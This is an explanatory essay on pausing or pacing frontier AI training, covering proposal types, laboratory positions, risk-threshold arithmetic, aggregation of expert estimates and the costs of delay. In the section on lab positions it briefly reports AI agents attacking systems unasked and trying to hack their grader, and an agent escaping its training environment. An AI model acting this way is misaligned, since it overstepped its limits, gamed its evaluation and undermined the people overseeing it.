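# Whether to pause frontier AI training when experts disagree about the risk and delay has costs

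## What would a pause on frontier AI training stop, and what must be weighed?

A pause on frontier AI training is a proposed temporary halt to training AI models more capable than any that exist. People could keep using existing models. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a pause. Since then, AI companies, their employees and outside researchers have proposed many variants, some lasting two weeks and some with no end date.

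Developers make a frontier model in stages. They first pretrain it by running enormous amounts of text through specialised chips until the model predicts text well. Next they use reinforcement learning, rewarding it for solving problems, writing code and behaving as they intend. The company can then use the model internally, sell access to it, or both. Running a finished model for users is called inference, and the chips, with the data centres and electricity that run them, are called compute. A rule can apply at any stage, which is one reason "pause" covers such different policies.

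The worry behind proposals for a pause is that people might lose control of a system more capable than they are. The catastrophe probability here means the chance that advanced AI, if launched at a given date, kills or permanently disempowers humanity. It must be weighed against the cost of delay, which is the deaths AI would have prevented, the income it would have brought, and the other dangers it would have reduced. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants the industry to slow down even though he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

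### Four things that "pause" can mean

In its plainest sense, a pause would stop training runs above some threshold. Regulators can set that threshold by compute, which leaves physical traces in chips and power use, or by capability, which is closer to what people fear but much harder to measure.

A government can also let a company finish training a model and then block its release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed giving the government this power, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's control over aircraft. Third parties would test large models for dangers in four areas (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could stop or reverse the release of a model that failed. Blocking release does a good deal to prevent misuse by customers but much less to prevent loss of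 control inside the laboratory, because a company can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

Another option is capping the pace, or "pacing", the word most of the industry now prefers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses it to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a jurisdiction. Amodei uses it to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, with no halt to training. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, objects that the term is vague and could cover many measures. That seems fair, because the term could describe a rule that slows training by a tenth or one that slows it by nine tenths.

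The last meaning is an open-ended ban, and here the choice of words matters. A pause ends by default, after a set time or once some condition holds. A moratorium lasts until someone decides to lift it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, prefers the moratorium for exactly this reason. When a pause runs out, development resumes unless somebody acts; under a moratorium it stays stopped until society finds a compelling case for going ahead. The notes to Ord's July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026) give his view that humanity has established neither the safety nor the legitimacy that creating superintelligence would require. (Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work.)

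Ord's view doesn't depend on the danger being close. His median date for AI capable of taking over the world is 2038, and he doubts that self-improving AI will set off an explosion of capability. He can't rule out such an explosion, though, or much earlier dates. If anything, that uncertainty strengthens the case against a fixed expiry date, since nobody knows in advance whether safety research will need six months or fifteen years. The same notes concede that a moratorium could backfire, for example by letting unused compute pile up.

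### What the public proposals would forbid

The 2023 letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The laboratories did not stop, and no government imposed a moratorium. Amodei now says the idea made little sense at the time because nobody could have explained what to do with the extra months. In his view, the models of 2023 could not deceive or act in the world well enough to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them for this purpose to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

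Later that year, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and pause only if evaluations found them, instead of on a fixed schedule. The developer that found such capabilities and other developers would then stop training and related research, work out precautions, and resume only once they met certain safety thresholds.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement. Its signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A laboratory could still train a model stronger than today's as long as it fell short of superintelligence, but the statement gives no way to tell where superintelligence begins. Formally, the prohibition would end when its conditions are met, like a pause.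 But someone would have to judge whether scientists agree and whether public support is strong enough, so in practice it is closer to Ord's moratorium.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want a treaty to halt development. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Under a treaty of this kind, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, measured in arithmetic operations, and track AI chips to check compliance. It would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. People could keep using current AI systems. The halt would have no fixed end date and would last until development could proceed without the danger.

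### Four ways to slow a single country's laboratories

In July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not yet ask for those tools to be used. Nolan (2026) reports more than 1,200 signers in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, while other reports give 1,134. About a week later, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes four options that a government could impose at home without waiting for a treaty.

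The simplest proposal is a temporary halt on improving frontier capabilities, including those of models that a company keeps to itself. One way to enforce it is to make companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group sees this as a stopgap until something better is ready, and admits that companies could still stockpile training data for later. The requirement would also leave companies no compute for safety experiments. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of these proposals, therefore treats such a halt separately from one in which the freed compute goes to safety research, though the two look alike from outside.

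Compute floors, which set minimum shares of a company's compute for particular uses, are less drastic than a pause. A company might have to devote at least 70 percent of its compute to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. It would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, because regulators can't easily tell safety research from capability research. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then pay for all of it and give the results to its competitors. The government would keep measuring capabilities and adjust the floors.

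The third option allows only older models to do AI research, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule slows progress a lot if AI is greatly speeding up AI research but has little effect if AI contributes little, so people who doubt the dramatic scenarios have less reason to oppose it. It also slows progress more than the floors do at high capability levels, where the group thinks extra time is most valuable. The group thinks a government should pick either the floors or this rule, not both.

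The fourth regime would cap risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger each company creates, and the company would have to keep it below a limit, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. The group considers this the best regime if a government can run it competently, but also the most vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious one.

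One percent a month sounds strict until the months add up. By Gan's conversion, a hazard of 0.01 a month comes to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Three companies running at the cap would together reach 40 percent in about 17 months. The AI Futures Project does not hide this. In its worked example, which it offers for illustration, AI advances from automating all coding to dominating top human experts in a year and a half, with a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover at full speed. The cap brings that down to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The group itself calls the threshold enormously high and sets it beside the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Its case for the cap rests on the comparison with 75 percent. (Gan has tested whether such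 a cap can hold together with a deadline on delay.)

The last three options have no expiry date; the government would tighten or relax the numbers as evidence came in. The AI Futures Project has also published a longer-term scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### Where the leading laboratories stand

In June 2026 Anthropic published a paper on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds itself, along with what Scientific American described as a call for a pause. Sceptics noted that the company had filed confidentially to go public days earlier. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train".

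Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed evaluators embedded in every frontier company, coordination among companies in democracies, and talks with China, and argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, as did Elon Musk, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed and Washington called it a hoax. By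 the end of the month, President Trump and six AI firms had nonetheless signed a voluntary accord, which, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes careful developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they could not.

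Yet much of what Anthropic is doing looks like pausing. It has put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. It has stopped general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. And for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making later ones more capable. This wait is a much shorter version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) contrasts it with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends. The law he sketches would also include capability thresholds that block the training of any model without matching gains in safety. For a company that reached such a threshold unprepared, the law would amount to a pause. He seems to reject a general halt that applies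 whether or not a company has done its safety work.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the company's CEO as saying that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In OpenAI's proposal, published the same day, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits "can increase over time" as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). To pass each limit, a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards are adequate. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI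 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's two leaders write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever instead emphasized the difficulty of stopping it, which they thought would take something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then.

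Altman and Brockman also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped the closed environment in which it was training. So two of the leading developers have each held back frontier training on their own within a few months. These cases show that a single company can halt training briefly, but they give little evidence about whether a whole industry could do so for long.

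OpenAI has suggested setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. But he doubts that perplexity is enough on its own, because it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, laboratories could game it, and a cap on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Days earlier, Ivanov had estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen about half as fast as the best models have improved overall (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds at the closed frontier, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity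 cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

### Expected value and the risk threshold

Most of the models in this literature compare continuing with waiting by expected value, which is the average value of a choice's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a good future with advanced AI is worth 100 if it starts now, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If launching now carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, its expected value is 0.8 × 100 = 80. If waiting five years halves that risk but lowers the value of the good future to 95, the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 95 = 85.5, so waiting is better. If the risk today is only 4 percent, halving it doesn't make up for the delay, and launching now is better (96 versus 93.1).

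The two choices tie at a risk of about 9.5 percent. That figure is the risk threshold, the catastrophe probability at which two named options are equally good. In general, if waiting costs a fraction c of the good future's value and multiplies the risk by k, the threshold is

p* = c / (1 − k(1 − c)).

The threshold therefore depends heavily on which two options are compared and what is assumed about them. If five years of waiting remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, it rises from 9.5 to about 34 percent. If waiting still halves the risk but loses 1 point instead of 5, it drops to 2 percent. Someone who is sure that waiting does nothing for safety should not wait at any level of risk short of certain doom.

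Much of the dispute over pausing is about k, how much protection extra time provides. Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 but argued for slowing down in 2026, which is consistent because he thinks extra time was nearly useless in 2023 and is valuable now. Gan argues that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Anyone who accepted the AI Futures Project's example figures, a 75 percent risk of a bad outcome at full speed and 40 percent under the cap, should choose the slower path unless the delay destroyed more than 58 percent of the value of a good outcome.

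Amodei objects to picturing AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The arithmetic can account for this if each option gets its own probability, as launching and waiting did above. An estimate of the probability of catastrophe therefore needs to specify what people would be doing in the meantime. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favors giving society the ability to restrain AI, but accepts that further learning could tip the balance against the forms of restraint actually available.

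The decision also depends on whose estimates are used. Suppose three experts agree that waiting halves the risk and loses 5 points, but put the risk of launching now at 2, 12 and 50 percent. If waiting is better above a threshold of 9.5 percent, the first expert should go on and the other two should wait. Their average estimate, about 21 percent, favours waiting, but it hides the fact that waiting would be a mistake by the first expert's own estimate. Decision theorists can instead keep the three estimates separate, in what they call a credal set. Weighing a pause therefore means working out the probability of catastrophe above which waiting is better than going on, and checking whether waiting is better on every expert's estimate or only on some.

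## How far apart are experts on the risk, and how can a decision use all their views?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity run from under 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent. The gap comes partly from real disagreement and partly from people answering different questions.

The most frequently cited estimate is 5 percent, which comes from a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The simplest question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5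 percent, but a minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Another version covered only catastrophes that happen because people can't control AI, and its median was 10 percent. The simplest question already includes those catastrophes, so they can't be more likely than the total, and the wording alone seems to have doubled the median.

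Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 percent. This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but it also shows that some of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts highly skilled in machine learning have had limited exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.

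The 2023 survey is also becoming dated. Its respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic, 35 percent chose slower and 39 percent chose faster. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two questions differ, so this is only weak evidence that opinion has moved.

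Other recent figures are harder to interpret because of who gave them. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a version of the plain question was about 50 percent, but these people had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the question. Nine tenths of their estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while human researchers' answers had ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

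### Estimates of different events

The table shows how much the events differ. The 2022 figures come from a study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarise. Its participants included superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supplies the figures for the forecasting site Metaculus and for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. The estimates by three researchers with experience inside the leading laboratories come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

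| Who | Event | Deadline or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | "Doom" | None given | Under 0.01% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction | By 2100 | About 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
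| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | Human extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI, 2026 | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Irreversible AI takeover | Development at full speed | 75%, as an illustration |

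The AI Futures Project's 75 percent is for an AI takeover, which could leave people alive, so it covers outcomes that the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction leaves out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general. Deadlines can also change when estimates are repeated. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026), who objects that no data support these probabilities, restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030".

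The conditions attached to each estimate matter most for a decision about pausing. Williams's 70 percent applies only if nobody regulates or slows AI. Someone who accepts that figure, but sees an 80 percent chance of an effective slowdown and a 5 percent risk after one, would put the overall risk at 18 percent. The survey's 5 percent is also an overall figure. It includes each respondent's guess about whether governments will step in, so it is probably lower than the risk the same people would give for launching at full speed. Applying the risk threshold requires the conditional estimate, which the large survey did not collect.

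Experts would still disagree if they all used the same definitions. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a study in which two groups estimated the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The sceptics put it at 0.1 percent and the concerned group put it at 25 percent. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. More data about current models might not resolve these differences.

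### Building a credal set

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that keeps the experts' estimates separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes it as a committee, with each distribution in the set representing one member's opinion.

Building one for a choice between launching now and waiting five years starts with the four possible outcomes: AI goes well either way, it ends in catastrophe only if launched now, it ends in catastrophe either way, or it ends in catastrophe only if people wait. An expert's distribution gives each outcome a probability, and the four add up to 100 percent. The three invented experts from earlier put the risk of launching now at 2, 12 and 50 percent and agree that waiting halves it.

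| | Goes well either way | Catastrophe only if launched now | Catastrophe either way | Catastrophe only after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Moderate | 88% | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| Pessimist | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

These three rows are the credal set. The lower probability of an event is its smallest probability in the set, and the upper probability is its largest. They are 2 and 50 percent for a catastrophe after launching now, and 1 and 25 percent for one after waiting. The upper probability of an event equals 1 minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen.

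The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the bounds of a set don't contain all the information in it. All three experts think waiting halves the risk, but a reader can see this only by comparing the two estimates in each expert's row. Someone who saw only the overlapping ranges, "2 to 50 percent" and "1 to 25 percent", might conclude that the experts disagree about whether waiting is safer.

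### What averaging discards

Suppose, as before, that a good future is worth 100 if it starts now and 95 if it starts in five years. Waiting loses about 4 points under the optimist's probabilities, gains 1.3 under the moderate's, and gains 21.3 under the pessimist's. It gains 6.2 points under the experts' average risk, but the average doesn't show that nearly all the gain comes from the pessimist's estimate.

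In *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Elkin (2021) describes two equally reliable doctors who put the chance that a treatment works at 30 and 90 percent. Their average, 60 percent, suggests that the evidence moderately favours the treatment, which neither doctor believes. The philosopher Martin Peterson had already argued that a precautionary appraisal should consider all expert views, including those of less prominent experts. He called this the ecumenical principle, and he distrusted combined probabilities because they look more precise than the evidence allows. His own rule uses beliefs instead of probabilities, and a policymaker may believe a claim if at least some experts do. Elkin objects that this lets the policymaker side with one influential expert and ignore everyone else, which the principle was supposed to prevent. Elkin proposes using the set of all the experts'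 probabilities, which in the medical example includes both 30 and 90 percent.

A decision-maker could fill the gaps in that union by adding every mixture of the experts' views, such as one that gives the optimist's view 75% of the weight and the pessimist's 25%. The lower and upper probabilities stay the same, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the numbers being averaged. For the same reason, if waiting is better than launching under every expert's probabilities, it is also better under every mixture of them.

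Filling in the set with mixtures of the experts' views can, however, make a compromise look better. If we drop the moderate and add a third option, a short wait that costs 1 point and removes 30 percent of the risk, the optimist would still rather launch now and the pessimist would still rather wait five years. But for a mixture of three parts optimist to one part pessimist, the short wait scores best, with 89.3 against 88.4 for the five-year wait and 86 for launching. The short wait therefore becomes a defensible choice, although neither expert ranks it first. This seems reasonable if the mixtures are themselves credible opinions, and less so if the two experts hold rival theories, only one of which can be right.

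Mixing experts' probabilities can also create a correlation that no expert believes in. Suppose two experts agree that a technical failure and a war are independent. One gives each event a 10 percent chance, which makes the chance of both 1 percent. The other gives each event 50 percent, which makes the chance of both 25 percent. An equal mixture of their views gives each event 30 percent and both together 13 percent, but if the events were independent, the chance of both would be 9 percent.

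### Why one number per expert isn't enough

The three invented experts disagree only about today's risk, but real experts also disagree about how fast safety work progresses, how much good the technology would do, and whether a pause would help at all. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, describes someone who has weighed the arguments about pausing and still can't say whether a pause would lower the risk or raise it. Such a person needs probability distributions that put some weight on the last column of the table above, where catastrophe happens only because people waited.

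It matters a great deal which beliefs about the risk go with which beliefs about safety progress. In the next table the risks are the same as before, but the experts now disagree about whether five years of waiting would remove 80 percent, 50 percent or only 5 percent of the risk (falls of about 28, 13 and 1 percent a year). In one version the pessimist expects the slowest safety progress, and in the other the fastest.

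| | Risk if launched now | Risk removed, pessimist expects slow progress | Gain from waiting | Risk removed, pessimist expects fast progress | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 2% | 80% | −3.4 | 5% | −4.8 |
| Moderate | 12% | 50% | +1.3 | 50% | +1.3 |
| Pessimist | 50% | 5% | −0.1 | 80% | +35.5 |
| Average gain | | | −0.7 | | +10.7 |

Someone who averaged the risks and the rates of progress separately would get a gain of 5.2 points in both versions and recommend waiting. But if the pessimist expects slow progress, waiting is worse on average. Even the pessimist, who sees a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, very slightly prefers to launch, because waiting would reduce that chance too little to make up for the harm of delay.

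One reason to expect the gloomy version is that someone who thinks making AI safe is extremely hard will tend to estimate both a high risk and slow progress. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want a halt with no fixed end date. To want that while expecting slow progress, they must think that delay does much less harm than a point a year, or that a long enough halt would eventually reach safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is closer to the hopeful version. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he thinks researchers could probably solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, if they had enough time, but that they won't have it on the current course.

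Two examples don't establish a pattern, and the surveys lack the data to establish one. Elkin calls an expert's probability for a single claim an opinion, and the expert's probabilities for all the possibilities under consideration a view. A credal set needs views, but the 2023 survey collected opinions about catastrophe and did not ask how the risk would change with five more years of research. *The Economics of p(doom)* breaks the risk into four component probabilities and reports that there were no known expert estimates for any of them. For now, anyone who builds a credal set from published figures has to guess most of the probabilities in each distribution.

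### Belief and plausibility

Lohn suggests asking experts for two numbers, belief and plausibility, instead of a single probability. For example, you might have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know that one side has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides definitely have no star. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, based on the sides already seen. The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance, which a single probability doesn't show.

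By this method, the sceptics and the concerned group could agree completely about the evidence for catastrophe. Lohn constructs a case in which both groups assign catastrophe a belief of 0.05 percent, but the sceptics have strong evidence against it and the concerned group has almost no evidence either way. That difference alone produces probabilities of 0.1 percent for the sceptics and 25 percent for the concerned group. If the real groups were like this, it would be useful for them to debate the evidence against catastrophe. Lohn doubts that they are, because the reasons they gave suggest that they also disagree about the evidence for it.

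The proposal has problems when it is used to combine experts' answers. Suppose one expert says 15 percent and another says 20. If the remainder of each answer is ignorance, their combined belief is 32 percent and their plausibility 100 percent. If the remainder is evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2 percent for both belief and plausibility, and another gives a belief of 3 percent and a plausibility of 32. Lohn calls this variety an important shortcoming. Both rules also assume that the experts bring independent evidence, but people who have read the same articles do not. The combined figures also do not always work as lower and upper probabilities. The proposal looks more useful for asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe than for merging their answers.

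### Who gets into the set

If a decision must respect every member of a credal set, one extreme member can settle it. Suppose again that waiting halves the risk. At LeCun's 0.01 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if it loses less than one part in 20,000 of the good future's value. At the 99.9 percent that *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, waiting is worthwhile unless it destroys 99.8 percent of that value. With both of them in the set, neither launching nor waiting is better on every view at any realistic loss from delay, whatever thousands of other researchers think.

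So a credal set needs entry rules, and each candidate rule has a cost. A requirement to know AI well admits the people whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, but they caution that these are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill. A requirement for a good forecasting record favours the superforecasters, whose records come from questions that resolve within a few years and not from unprecedented events decades away. Averaging within professions before building the set makes it much narrower. Karger's superforecasters, AI experts, nuclear and biological risk specialists, and general existential risk experts had medians of 0.38, 3, 2 and 4.75 percent. All four are below the 9.5 percent threshold from the earlier example, so a set made of these medians would favour going ahead, while a set made of individuals would be split. (These are also figures for extinction alone, which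 leaves out part of the catastrophe in question.)

DiGiovanni concedes that any exact boundary for the set is arbitrary, but argues that a single number is more arbitrary. Averaging the set just moves the arbitrary choice into the weights. That seems right, but a small change in the weights usually changes the answer slightly, while adding one more member to the set can change it completely.

One advantage of a set over an average is that repeating an estimate doesn't change the set. If someone added Kauk's 241 language models to a panel of ten people, the models' answers would dominate the average, even though they are hardly independent, since developers trained the models on much of the same text. Adding them would not move the bounds of a set that already ran from 2 to 50 percent.

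The most defensible entry rule would probably require each member to give probabilities for the same event, by the same date, under each policy on offer, and to explain what evidence would change them. This would exclude most published figures, including famous ones at both ends, without anyone having to judge whether they are too high or too low. Dropping the extreme estimates is simpler but achieves less than one might expect. A rule that dropped every estimate below 0.1 percent would remove LeCun's but keep the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. At that level of risk, a five-year wait that halves the risk is worthwhile only if it loses less than about 0.2 percent of the good future's value.

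## What does a year of delay cost, and to whom?

In the examples so far, waiting five years reduced a good future's value by 5 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration. A realistic estimate has to be based on death rates, growth forecasts and guesses about other dangers, and it depends even more on whose interests count.

### Deaths

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this number to argue against long delays. He compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery that might kill the patient, who will die without it.

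Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live about 1,400 years on average, and in a world of eight billion, fewer than 6 million would die each year. He also considers a much weaker case, in which ageing stays untreated and people gain only 20 years of life.

Matthew Barnett, who wants AI development to go faster, gives a reason to expect large medical gains from AI in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*. He points out that stories in which AI kills everyone usually give it very powerful technology, such as molecular machines that match or surpass living cells, and such technology could also cure ageing. This is a good reply to those stories, but an AI that took control through hacking and persuasion would not need medical skill.

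Even good treatments would take time to reach people. Bostrom expects AI just short of superintelligence to lower death rates slowly, because many new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then spread around the world. Barnett argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have made MRI scanners common, because they depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction, that research alone could not create.

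Such lags mostly change who dies because of a delay, rather than how many. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2030 and its treatments reach everyone in 2040. If both come a year later, the people who die in 2030 are no worse off, since the treatments would have come too late for them anyway, but people who die in 2040 miss treatments that could have saved them. If yearly deaths stay at about 62 million, the number of lives lost to a year's delay is 62 million times the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent, even if the treatments spread gradually. That is about 6 million lives if the share is a tenth, and 56 million if it is nine tenths. Fewer lives are lost if people can use the extra year to prepare trials, factories and hospitals, so that treatments arrive only a few months late.

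Barnett estimates that a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths. That is too high, because at today's rate about 620 million people will die from all causes in ten years.

Sixty-two million deaths a year is about 0.8 percent of the world's population. So someone with an average chance of dying, who expects AI to bring a very long life and cares only about living to see it, should accept a year's delay if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Consistent with this threshold, Barnett would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten points, but not a decade's delay to cut it by one.

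Bostrom's models make waiting look more harmful than that. They assume people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, which is reasonable, but they get that average from a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, over three times the real one. The real rate is lower because many people alive today are young, and few of them will die soon. The difference is large for waits of a few years. If waiting five years halves the risk, as in the earlier examples, Bostrom's death rate makes launching immediately better than waiting whenever the risk is below about 20 percent. With the real death rate and his other assumptions unchanged, the threshold is about 7 percent.

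### Income

Forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares several, from an extra 0.12 percentage points a year to growth of 30 percent a year. It attributes the gap largely to what people expect AI to become. The high forecasts assume AI that can do almost any intellectual task and improve itself, while the low ones cover only recent models, such as GPT-4, and assume slow adoption.

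Economists who take very capable AI seriously can still expect modest growth because of what they call weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the economy as tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the tasks that improve slowest limit overall growth. Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, so by this logic even unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Even so, automation accounts for around half of past growth in their model, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave.

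Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites two figures from their paper, output about 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, where AI makes the whole economy improve at the pace of computer chips, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth at 30 percent or more by then, because its author expects automation to come sooner.

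Much of the disagreement is about how quickly machines take over the last human tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Existing models represent the bottlenecks crudely. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and growth, for example, uses a single constant for how human and AI labour complement each other, and leaves out laws that might reserve some work for human lawyers or judges.

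The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, among others, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' median forecast for American growth was 2.5 percent a year. Its working-paper version compares this with typical baselines of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. The economists also considered a rapid scenario, in which by 2030 AI outperforms all software engineers and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. They gave this scenario a 14 percent chance and expected it to bring growth of 3.5 percent, with an 80 percent interval of 1 to 7 percent for 2050. They answered before the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer of 2026, so they might now think rapid progress is more likely, though that wouldn't necessarily change how much growth they expect from it.

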